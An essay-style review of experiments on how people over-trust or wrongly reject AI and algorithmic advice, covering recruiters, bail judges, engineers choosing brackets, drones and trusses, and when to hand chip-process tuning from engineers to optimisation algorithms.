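People have less reason to check a system as it improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either accept a machine's answer or spend effort on a check that guarantees the right one. The person checks only if the chance of an error is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. Suppose that fraction is a tenth. If the machine's answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, the person checks and is never wrong. If a better machine's answer has a 95 percent chance, the person skips the check and is wrong one time in twenty, so the better machine leads to worse decisions.

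Strictly speaking, the reviewer in this model isn't biased, because the effort would outweigh the benefit to them. But an employer may lose far more from a failed part than the reviewer does.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so each candidate's true ability was on record. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI whose recommendations were right in about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly all cases, and they learned its accuracy from their instructions.

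The unaided group spent about 20 seconds on each application. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent nine or ten seconds longer, while those with the 85 percent AI spent no longer. On a ten-point score that combined accuracy with stated confidence, the worse AI raised results by 0.31 points and the better one by 0.10, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the two AI groups (*p* = 0.51). The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time when they have a better AI, but weak evidence that they decide worse as a result.

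Checking also takes skill, which fades without use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets out of practice, and a takeover is likely to happen in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal. People are also bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

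Shaw and Nave cite a study of AI-assisted endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which reports that physicians' unaided performance can deteriorate after they have repeatedly deferred to the AI. Similarly, an engineer who has stopped making rough stress calculations by hand has no figure of their own to compare with the program's.

### Defaults and blame

A proposal also changes the consequences for the person who ignores it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case where the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of the information behind it. Bail judges in Kentucky already received a score for each defendant's risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court. In June 2011, a new policy kept the scoring method the same but added a recommendation that judges not make release conditional on money if the score was low or moderate.

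Among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This range accounts for the roughly one-fifth of cases in which judges had not been using the scores until the policy required them to. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, about whom judges could hardly have learned anything new from the score.

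Albright attributes this to liability. If a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish the judges' motives. They also don't show that the decisions got worse, and a recommendation may be good even if people follow it to protect themselves.

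McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how such a motive can do harm. In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky option. Playing safe when there was no need costs *c*₁, and taking a risk that goes wrong costs *c*₂. Someone who cares only about these losses takes the risk as long as the probability of a bad outcome is no more than

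*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

The model then adds a personal cost, Δ, for making a mistake against the recommendation. It might be an audit, a reprimand or just a worse feeling. If the program recommends the risky option, the person now accepts a probability of up to

(*c*₁ + Δ) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ),

and if it recommends the safe one, only up to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

Suppose a company must choose between a heavy bracket and a light one that might fail. Needless weight costs 1 unit and a failure costs 9, so the company would want the light bracket if its chance of failure is at most 10 percent. Let Δ, the engineer's added penalty for being wrong after overriding the program, be 2. If the program recommends the light bracket, the engineer will accept a chance of failure of up to 3/12, or 25 percent. An engineer who knows of a vibration load that nobody entered, and therefore puts the chance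 of failure at 20 percent, will still approve the light bracket, so the private information that justified having a reviewer does not affect the decision. If the program recommends the heavy bracket, the engineer's limit falls to 1/12, or 8.3 percent, and the engineer will sometimes accept weight that the company would rather avoid.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the program should sometimes make no recommendation, particularly when it is least certain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information but also removes the penalty for disagreeing, and decisions improve in their worked example. A firm could also try to reduce that penalty, Δ, directly, for instance by reviewing approvals that went wrong as strictly as overrides that did.

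### Rejecting a better algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the opposite error in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments, participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's or the person's future forecasts. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

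In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found a way to reduce this aversion. Participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their own forecasts became more accurate as a result. The size of the change allowed made little difference, so people apparently wanted some control but did not much mind how little. This suggests a compromise for numerical settings, in which the engineer can adjust the program's value within a narrow band. The band limits the damage from a harmful correction, but it also blocks the large change that an engineer with important private information would need to make.

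*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what looks like the reverse. The researchers gave people advice on numerical estimates and forecasts, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. In most of the experiments, people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

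These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while most of Logg and colleagues' had not. The comparisons also differ. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight of advice in Logg and colleagues' work at about 0.45, whereas people typically give advice from other people a weight of only about 0.3. So people may well prefer an algorithm to another person and still give it too little weight. If the algorithm deserves a weight of 0.8, someone who gives it 0.45 shows appreciation compared with how people usually treat each other's advice, but aversion compared with the weight it deserves.

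Physicians have also made poor use of language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. Physicians in the first experiment may have distrusted the model, but they may also have asked it the wrong questions or overlooked the useful parts of long answers.

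### Both errors in the same people

The published averages in Dell'Acqua's "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" suggest that recruiters rejected correct AI recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones, although the study is known for showing over-reliance on AI. Recruiters who had an AI that was 85 percent accurate followed its recommendation in about 74 percent of cases and were right in about 75 percent. We can use these figures to estimate roughly what happened in every 100 applications.

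| | Recruiter follows the AI | Recruiter rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (85)** | 67 | 18 |
| **AI wrong (15)** | 7 | 8 |

The recruiters accepted about half of the wrong recommendations, which is consistent with inattention. But they also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Because there were many more right recommendations than wrong ones, they lost 18 correct decisions by rejecting right recommendations and 7 by accepting wrong ones. In the break-even formula, *d* was 0.52 and *f* was 0.21, a ratio of about 2.4, below the 5.7 needed to break even. The recruiters would have done ten points better by following the AI every time. Even those told that the AI was right more than 99 percent of the time went against it in about 15 percent of cases.

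One person can easily make both kinds of error, for instance by always choosing a value halfway between their own and the program's. Trust also changes with recent events. An engineer may approve everything for months, see one bracket fail, and then spend weeks redoing sound designs.

Another cause is misplaced confidence. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who felt sure of their own planning asked for advice less often and used less of it, while those who felt sure of the AI asked more often and used more. Neither kind of confidence had a detectable relation to whether people included the missing step, though few in any group did. People who trust the AI where they feel weak and themselves where they feel strong will make both errors if they misjudge their strengths and weaknesses.

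Experience doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices and did just as well with right ones. But among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points in the experienced group and 17 in the less experienced group. The experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which was a disadvantage when the AI was rarely wrong.

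### What reduces the errors

Since general suspicion mostly exchanges one error for the other, a remedy has to make people better at telling good proposals from bad.

Explanations often fail to achieve this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent account of why a rib belongs in a certain place makes the design sound well founded but gives the engineer nothing to test. If the engineer instead sees the loads that the solver applied next to those in the specification, comparing them takes a minute. That comparison would have exposed the errors made by the designers whom Gmeiner and colleagues studied. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes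 harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs, one of which had people commit to a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

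The method is also awkward for design work. A radiologist can form an opinion of an X-ray in a minute or two, but an engineer can't design a separate bracket each time for comparison. Writing down beforehand where the stress should peak, and roughly how high, would be more realistic. But a person who has committed to a figure may defend it, which would make algorithm aversion worse.

Feedback has some of the best evidence behind it. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92 percent, compared with 88). So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong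 ones, not just more suspicious, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

Those participants got feedback within seconds, whereas an engineer may wait months for a physical test. Feedback can also backfire, because it shows people the program's mistakes. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model's mistakes led participants to abandon it, even when they also saw that it outperformed them.

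Warnings about particular cases avoid the wait. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation.

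The lights were based on ratings from three language models, each from a different developer. Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The light also depends on the other models detecting what the first one missed. A design team could build something similar by running a second solver and flagging the brackets where the two disagree. But if both solvers take their loads from the same input file, a wrong load will get a green light, and an engineer who relies on the light will have one more reason not to check the load.

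## Experiments with engineers who accept or reject AI suggestions

Nandy and colleagues used designs from GE's bracket contest to test whether engineers, like recruiters and radiologists, reject good advice and accept bad advice. Ninety people took part, 33 in 2021 and 57 in 2023. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, and nearly all were students.

### Choosing between two brackets

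Each participant made 30 choices between two brackets. The screen showed a 3D model of each one, a picture of how it deformed under load, and a graph of its mass and maximum displacement. In the second experiment, the graph also gave the estimated printing time. Participants then saw a suggestion to choose one of the two. They read that it came from an optimisation model trained on many designs and might be wrong. No such model existed. The researchers had ranked the brackets in advance and decided which suggestions would be right.

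By that ranking, one bracket was better in 21 of the 30 pairs, and the other nine pairs were near ties. The suggestion pointed to the better bracket in 15 of those 21 pairs (71 percent) and to the worse one in the other six. Participants began with four practice pairs and learned how many they had got right, but not which ones, and they got no feedback after that.

In the first experiment, when one bracket was better, participants followed the AI's suggestion 57 percent of the time and picked the better bracket 76 percent of the time. They rejected 83 percent of the wrong suggestions and 27 percent of the right ones.

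| | Participant follows the suggestion | Participant rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion right (71)** | 52 | 19 |
| **Suggestion wrong (29)** | 5 | 24 |

Rejecting wrong suggestions raised the participants' score by about 24 points, and rejecting right ones lowered it by about 19. They therefore finished about 5 points above the 71 percent they would have scored by accepting everything. If they had rejected the same wrong suggestions and none of the right ones, they would have scored 95 percent.

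The 5-point advantage depended on the suggestions being fairly inaccurate. The participants were about 3.1 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one, and at this level of accuracy, that ratio must exceed 2.5 to improve on accepting every suggestion. If the suggestions had been right 80 percent of the time and the participants had rejected right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would have scored 75 percent, 5 points worse than if they had accepted them all.

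In the second experiment, some participants also saw a similar bracket that the model would have suggested, as a kind of explanation. Seeing this example made no detectable difference.

| | First experiment | Second, no explanation | Second, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Rejected wrong suggestions | 83% | 67% | 83% |
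| Rejected right suggestions | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Followed the suggestion on near ties | 78% | 45% | 44% |

All these figures are medians across participants, and medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up. They do in the first experiment, but in the second, the rejection rates of the group without an explanation imply a score of about 73 percent, while the median score was 76 percent.

A bigger problem is that nobody made the choices without suggestions. Someone who never looked at the suggestions and picked the better bracket 76 percent of the time would agree with the suggestion in 61 percent of choices, and would appear to reject 76 percent of the wrong suggestions and 24 percent of the right ones. The results of the second experiment look much like this. The participants may have considered the suggestions and turned some down, or they may have made their own choices and sometimes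 disagreed with the suggestions.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which pools data from several experiments on AI-assisted decisions, shows how to separate these possibilities. It counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measures how often the person switched. Where an experiment did not record first answers, the paper estimates them from a control group that worked without AI. The bracket experiments did not record first answers or include such a control group.

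The first experiment also does not establish that people were better at rejecting wrong suggestions (83 percent) than at accepting right ones (73 percent). The right and wrong suggestions came with different pairs of brackets, and the researchers did not swap them between participants, so the pairs with wrong suggestions may just have been easier. When Nandy and colleagues analysed individual choices and allowed for differences between pairs, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

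Participants had a good idea of how reliable the suggestions were. Asked how often the model had picked the better design, they gave a median answer of 70 percent in the first experiment, and 70 and 60 percent in the two groups of the second. So those who rejected good advice generally did not misjudge the model's reliability by much. They may have thought they could do better than the model, and on average they did slightly better.

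### Near ties

For the nine near-tied pairs, the researchers chose the suggested bracket arbitrarily, so someone who ignored the suggestion would agree with it about half the time. But participants in the first experiment agreed with it 78 percent of the time.

Most people chose the suggested bracket even when it bent more, so a preference for stiff brackets does not explain why they followed the suggestions. Their choices split more evenly when the two brackets had almost the same mass and displacement. Far more people followed the suggestion when one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer, which made the trade-off hard to judge. One of the most accurate participants described comparing the ratios of weight and deflection as a rule of thumb, and turning to the model when the points on the graph were too close to choose between.

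Following the suggestion on near ties is reasonable for someone who believes that a better answer exists but can't find it. Participants who did so more often also tended to score higher on the other pairs (a correlation of 0.36). But neither design in a near tie was better overall, so choosing between them meant judging a trade-off between weight and bending. On these figures, a company that keeps an engineer in the process to make that judgement would often get an arbitrary choice that the engineer had approved.

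The effect disappeared when participants had three objectives. They followed arbitrary suggestions about 45 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from half. Nandy and colleagues suspect that two objectives gave people too little information to decide, but that when printing time was added as a third, many worked through the objectives in their own order.

That may be right, but the third objective was one of several changes. The second experiment also used different people and different pairs of brackets, and took place more than two years later. ChatGPT came out in between, and students in 2023 may have had different ideas about how far to trust a computer's suggestion.

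### What makes a suggestion wrong

The scores in these experiments depend on how the brackets were ranked. Nandy and colleagues found the Pareto front of all 381 brackets, removed the designs on it, and found the front of the remainder. They repeated this until every bracket belonged to a layer, which gave 21 layers with two objectives. If two brackets were at least four layers apart, the one in the earlier layer counted as better. Brackets in the same layer counted as equivalent.

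A bracket in an earlier layer does not have to beat the other one on both measures. Suppose bracket A weighs 300 grams and bends 1.0 millimetre, and no other entry matches it on both. It belongs to the first layer. Bracket B weighs 600 grams and bends 0.8 millimetres. The contest also contains these four:

- 400 grams and 0.5 millimetres
- 450 grams and 0.6 millimetres
- 500 grams and 0.7 millimetres
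- 550 grams and 0.75 millimetres

Each of the four beats the next on both measures, and the last beats B, so B falls into the fifth layer and ranks below A. But an engineer choosing only between A and B who needs the part to bend less than 0.9 millimetres should pick B.

Participants often rejected a suggestion that the ranking counted as right when the suggested bracket was lighter but bent more. The ranking weighted mass and displacement equally, but participants had no instruction to do the same. Several reasoned that a part that holds up a jet engine should be strong first and light second. Others judged the brackets by how the stress was distributed, which the ranking did not include. One participant worked out that the model weighted all factors equally but still scored lower than others, probably because this person kept putting one objective first.

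In those cases, the experiment counts a correction as harmful even though a chief engineer might consider it sensible. Some of the 19 points lost to rejecting correct suggestions may come from such cases, but how many cannot be determined from the published figures.

Even with equal weights, the adviser's measured accuracy depends on how a tie is defined. In a later check, Nandy and colleagues also treated brackets as tied if they were within 1 percent of the front, measured against the full range of each objective, and then tried 5 percent. The suggestions and the participants' answers stayed the same, but the adviser's accuracy in the first experiment rose from 71 percent to 73 and then 80. In the second, it fell to 65 and then rose to 79. The main finding held under every definition: people followed the suggestions less often than someone who always picked the better bracket would have.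 The comparison with blind acceptance depends more on the definition, because an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time is harder to beat.

### Drones in pictures and in numbers

The same problem affects *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, which tested how the presentation of AI-generated designs affects people's choices. The participants were 156 students, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and the rest were taking an engineering design course. They had to pick the best drone for each of three jobs, such as carrying monitoring equipment over a wildfire. One job had 2 candidate designs, one had 8 and one had 16. Participants saw each set of candidates as interactive 3D pictures, as performance figures with a chart, and as both together.

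Participants found the best design most often when they saw only the numbers. They did much worse with pictures alone, and adding pictures to the numbers generally worsened their choices. In the two-design problem, 155 people chose the better but odd-looking drone from the numbers alone, and 55 of them switched to the more conventional one when they also saw pictures. In the 16-design problem, 14 of the 66 people who had picked the best design from the numbers switched to one particular, more conventional drone.

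Some participants said they preferred symmetrical drones because they expected them to be easier to manufacture or cheaper to maintain, and one doubted that the drone with the best figures would "actually work in real life". Engineers are supposed to contribute this kind of private information, but people might also give these reasons to justify a dislike of strange shapes.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the 55 people spoiled a good choice or noticed a real weakness. Its measure of quality came from a simulator and gave equal weight to hover time, cost and two measures of lift. If an asymmetrical drone would be harder to repair or to control in a crosswind, and the simulator left that out, a participant who rejected it for that reason would still be marked wrong. Someone would have to build and fly the drones to find out.

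The researchers also changed their definition of the best design after collecting the data. Results for the 8- and 16-design problems differed sharply under the original definition, but not under the new one. The researchers consider the new definition more objective, and it may be, but the change shows that a score for human judgement can depend heavily on how the best design is defined.

Accuracy was lower with 8 or 16 designs than with 2, and the researchers suggest that long lists overload people. Some of the drop would occur anyway, because a person guessing would be right 50% of the time with 2 designs but only about 6% of the time with 16.

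In practice, a design team could look at the figures before the pictures. An engineer who changes their mind after seeing the pictures then has to explain why, and colleagues can check the explanation (for example, "the rotors are too close to the body for a mechanic to reach").

### Confidence after good and bad advice

Choosing between two finished designs is simpler than most design work, where someone who rejects a suggestion has to come up with an alternative. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an experiment closer to most design work. One hundred mechanical engineering students worked on trusses, frameworks of connected bars like those in a bridge. In each of 30 problems, the student saw a truss and had to make the next change to increase its strength relative to its weight.

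Each student first chose a move alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then either accepted it or made any other move. A good final move earned 5 points and a bad one lost 5, so students learned immediately whether they had decided correctly. For half the students, the AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first 20 problems and 20 percent of the time in the last ten. The other half started with the 20 percent AI and then switched to the 80 percent one. Nobody told the students about the switch.

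Because the students committed to a move before seeing the suggestion, we know how good they were without help. Over the first 20 problems, their unaided moves would have scored an average of −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, so about a third of the moves were good. Students with the good AI would have scored far higher by accepting every suggestion. Those with the bad AI had a harder task, because rejecting a bad suggestion left them with their own move, which was usually bad too.

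Chong and colleagues then asked which students did best in those first 20 problems. With the good AI, neither skill nor self-confidence was detectably related to the final score. With the bad AI, skilled students scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), and so did students who were more confident after the first few problems. Confident students also relied less on the bad AI, but skilled students did not rely on it noticeably less, so skill with trusses was apparently not enough to make them suspicious of bad advice.

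It is hard to tell whether low confidence led students to rely on the bad AI or resulted from it, since students who followed bad advice lost points and may have lost confidence as a result. But students who reported low confidence before the first problem, when they had not yet lost any points, also relied more on the bad AI. With 50 students in each group and many correlations tested, some of the smaller patterns may be due to chance.

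The researchers conclude that the students were overconfident, because their average self-confidence, between 0.39 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher than their rescaled skill. This is weak evidence because the scale ran from "very bad" to "very good" at designing trusses, so a student who answered "neutral" was not predicting that half of the moves would succeed.

*Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes how students' confidence changed throughout the experiment. Bad advice reduced their confidence in the AI, but good advice did not increase it, a pattern that resembles algorithm aversion. Their self-confidence was unaffected at first, then fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even among the students whose AI had just become much better.

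A related experiment with chess positions found that a poor AI lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that their self-confidence drove the decision to accept or reject its suggestions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* explains this by saying that people blame themselves for the AI's failures, trust their own judgement less, and go on relying on bad advice. If so, a run of bad suggestions can make the same person more likely to reject good suggestions, because they doubt the program, and to accept bad ones, because they doubt their ability to correct it.

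An engineer who gets a bad result after accepting a proposal might avoid this by checking where the fault arose. That would have been easy in the truss experiment, since the student's own first move was on record next to the AI's. The students learned whether the final move was good, but they could not tell from that alone whether the move they had given up would have been better.

### Longer tasks and teams

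Researchers need a group that works without an AI to find out whether access to one improves designs. In *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021), 37 students designed drones with an AI's help and 33 designed them alone. The students assembled the drones from batteries, motors with rotors, and wings in two 20-minute sessions. The AI suggested drones from a database that were similar to the current design, each chosen to improve range, speed, payload or cost.

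The goals became harder as the session went on. An early goal was to fly 20 miles, and a later one was to carry 15 pounds for 18 miles at 10 miles an hour with a drone costing no more than $4,000. Nobody met the hardest set of goals, and only two people, one from each group, met all the others.

Students with the AI submitted more distinct designs, and their drones scored higher on a combined measure (range times speed times payload, divided by cost) at the first three levels of difficulty. At the fourth level, the difference in quality was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061). Song and colleagues conclude that the AI helps most with moderately complex goals.

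The quality scores don't support that conclusion very well. The gap between the groups was about as large at the fourth level (0.68 standard deviations) as at the third (0.66), and the fourth-level gap may have missed significance because so few drones got that far. The number of successful drones is better evidence, since the AI's help made a clear difference to how many met the third level of goals and much less to how many met the fourth. Students working alone also improved as they went along, which narrowed the gap.

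This experiment measured the effect of having the AI, not the effect of each decision to accept or change the drones it designed. A student may have gained from the AI while rejecting many of its best suggestions.

Teams have had more mixed results. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, gave some teams an AI for truss design and changed the problem abruptly partway through. The AI helped low-performing teams before the change, but high-performing teams did worse with it throughout. According to the university's summary in *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, teams with the AI started ahead, but teams without it later caught up or overtook them. The summary attributes this to mental overload and an "illusion of success" in the strong teams.

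Nandy and colleagues also cite the truss experiment's finding that teams often stopped exploring designs themselves once they started following the AI. This would explain how an early lead could disappear. A team that takes the program's good design at the start has a better truss but knows less about why it works, which matters when the loads or supports change. It would also explain why strong teams lost more, since they had more productive exploration to give up. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared whole teams, so it does not show how a strong team would have performed if it had kept the AI and rejected more of its suggestions.

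A later experiment by Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Adaptation Through Communication*, did not find the same harm. The researchers asked teams to design a fleet of delivery drones and run it at a profit. Some teams had five people, and others had three people and two AI partners. Midway through, the researchers changed the constraints in ways that the AI partners could not see. Only the people could act on the new constraints, which were private information in the strict sense.

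The mixed teams performed about as well as the all-human teams after the change, with two fewer people. They did this by communicating more. Carnegie Mellon University reports that their communication nearly tripled after the change, mostly because people were directing the AI partners, and that some members seem to have taken on the job of "AI handler". Members of the mixed teams felt they had not worked together well.

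This suggests that people can correct for information the program lacks if they know it is missing. Here the change was sudden and obvious, but an engineer whose program has never received the vibration load gets no such signal. The correction also took time and attention, which a comparison of profits leaves out.

AI assistance does not always harm coordination. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* found that teams with AI assistance coordinated and communicated better, provided the AIs had suitable interfaces. How an AI contributes may therefore matter as much as its accuracy, because it is less of a burden to consult a program when you want to than to keep an AI partner informed.

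### From students to practising engineers

Only five of Nandy and colleagues' 90 participants described themselves as working professionals, and the truss and drone experiments also relied on students. Experienced engineers would probably spot more faults and know more that the program does not, but they might also dismiss more good advice, as the professional forecasters did in the work on algorithm appreciation. Because these differences would have opposite effects, the student results can't simply be raised or lowered to account for experience.

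The bracket experiments also used short sessions in which participants could not test an alternative, ask a colleague or come back to a choice the next day, and nothing depended on the outcome. An engineer with more time and a solver should be able to avoid some harmful corrections, but one with a deadline and 30 other parts to approve may be no more careful than the students were.

The AI was also either imaginary or old by current standards. The program that helped the students in Song and colleagues' study took its drone designs from a database built by a small neural network. Unlike a language model, it could not read a specification, answer questions or explain a choice. Current systems are probably right more often, which raises the break-even ratio, and they do more of the work before anyone sees a result.

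*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports an industrial test in which two engineers at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components, supervised an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to process a new set of loads for a structure at the rear of an engine so that the company's software could calculate the structure's strength.

Compared with the previous set, the new data had a different file format, new names for some points on the structure, imperial instead of metric units, and a separate instruction to increase certain forces by 4 percent. An ordinary script would fail visibly because of the format, and the renamed points would stop the structural analysis later. The unconverted units and the missing 4 percent increase would cause no error message, so the engineer would get plausible results for the wrong loads.

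The agent found all four differences. One engineer, who was used to such tools, approved its seven-step plan and inspected the results at the end. The other had never worked this way and asked for one step at a time, checking each before going on. Both got the same correct output. The researchers then ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and it succeeded every time.

Under the statistical method that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use, ten consecutive passes show with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is at least 74 percent. Showing a rate of at least 90 percent with the same confidence requires 29 consecutive passes, and showing at least 99 percent requires 299.

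The larger gap for studying human correction is that the agent made no mistakes, so the engineers had none to catch. Checking step by step helped the second engineer learn the task, but it can't have improved a result that was already right. The researchers also worry that supervising agents could become exhausting, as they see happening in software engineering, and a tired reviewer is less likely to notice a 4 percent error. To test the reviewers, someone would have to leave that correction out of a few runs without telling them, and compare how often they notice the omission with each way of checking.

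## When to hand control from the engineer to the algorithm

Many design problems take dozens of trials, and the value of an engineer's judgement can change along the way. An engineer may save money in the first ten trials by ruling out hopeless settings, then waste money in the last ten by trying to fine-tune the design by hand. A company therefore has to decide both whether engineers should intervene and when.

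The most detailed evidence comes from chipmaking. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, had engineers and algorithms compete to solve the same problem at the lowest cost-to-target (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023).

### The plasma-etch game

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide using plasma, an electrically charged gas. Each player submitted recipes that set 11 parameters, such as pressure, power, gas flow and wafer temperature. For each recipe, a simulator returned a cross-section picture of the hole and six measurements, including the hole's width at the top and the etching speed. A recipe won only if all six measurements met the target. The players did not know how the simulator worked.

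Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 to run the machine. Testing four recipes therefore cost a player $5,000 in one batch or $8,000 one at a time. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target.

Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. All six improved quickly at first, then slowed as they struggled to get every measurement right at once. Kanarik and colleagues call these stages rough tuning and fine-tuning. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

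The researchers then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each. Each run started with 32 recipes spread across the whole range of settings, then tested one recipe at a time. The researchers stopped a run if it reached $105,000 without meeting the target. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers let one losing run continue, and it met the target after spending $739,000.

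Next, the researchers combined the two. They marked five transfer points on the expert's path, from A (earliest) to E (latest). At each point, an algorithm received the results of all the expert's trials so far and a narrower range of settings that the expert had chosen. From then on, the algorithm picked every recipe. They again ran each combination 100 times.

| Model used by the algorithm | Runs that beat the expert, algorithm alone | Runs that beat the expert, transfer at A |
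|---|---|---|
| Linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

A transfer at A helped the algorithms a great deal, but more than half of the runs still cost more than the expert working alone. The median cost fell as the transfer moved from A to C and rose again after C. All three algorithms did best at C, where the median cost with the Gaussian process was $52,000, including the expert's trials. This was just under half the benchmark.

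### Why the cost rises on either side

The total cost has two parts:

total cost = cost of the expert's trials + cost of the algorithm's trials.

Handing over control later always increases the cost of the engineer's tests. It reduces the cost of the algorithm's trials only if the extra data help the algorithm. The engineers typically tested four recipes per batch, at $5,000 a batch, while each of the algorithm's trials cost $2,000. One more batch from the engineer therefore pays for itself only if it saves the algorithm at least three trials.

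Before C, the extra data saved more than they cost, because an algorithm with no knowledge of plasma spends most of its early trials in regions that an engineer would never consider. After C, the expert was already fine-tuning, and the expert's recipes cost as much as before but gave the algorithm little new information. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 percent of their recipes, whereas the algorithms changed many at once. Changing one or two settings makes it easy to see what each change does but hard to satisfy six requirements that depend on several settings together.

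The narrower range of settings was a large part of the expert's contribution, and it evidently helped at least as much as a good search method. A random recipe within that range had a 0.27 percent chance of success, 90 times the chance in the full range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that guessing inside the narrower range would beat the expert 13 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did alone in the full range.

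The best transfer point depends on the problem. Kanarik and colleagues expect that with looser targets the right side of the V might disappear, because little fine-tuning would be needed. If an engineer only needs to retune a working recipe for another machine, the right side might dominate, and the algorithm should take over almost immediately. Problems with many more settings might need the engineer for longer.

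The $52,000 figure also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers found point C by trying all five points. An engineer in the middle of a project has to guess where the bottom of the V lies. The stall in progress that marks the start of fine-tuning is a reasonable signal to hand over control, but nobody in the game had to act on it. The benchmark is also one engineer's single attempt, and another attempt by the same person might have cost more or less. The V shape also appeared in other engineers' data, though the savings varied.

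### What happens if the engineer steps back in

Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to "resist intervening" after the transfer, because intervening could raise costs without any guarantee of success. The game didn't test this, since the expert gave up control completely at the transfer point. The warning is an inference from the right side of the V, where more of the expert's trials added cost. But the expert ran those trials alone, and an engineer who watches the algorithm and overrides one recipe in twenty might do better or worse.

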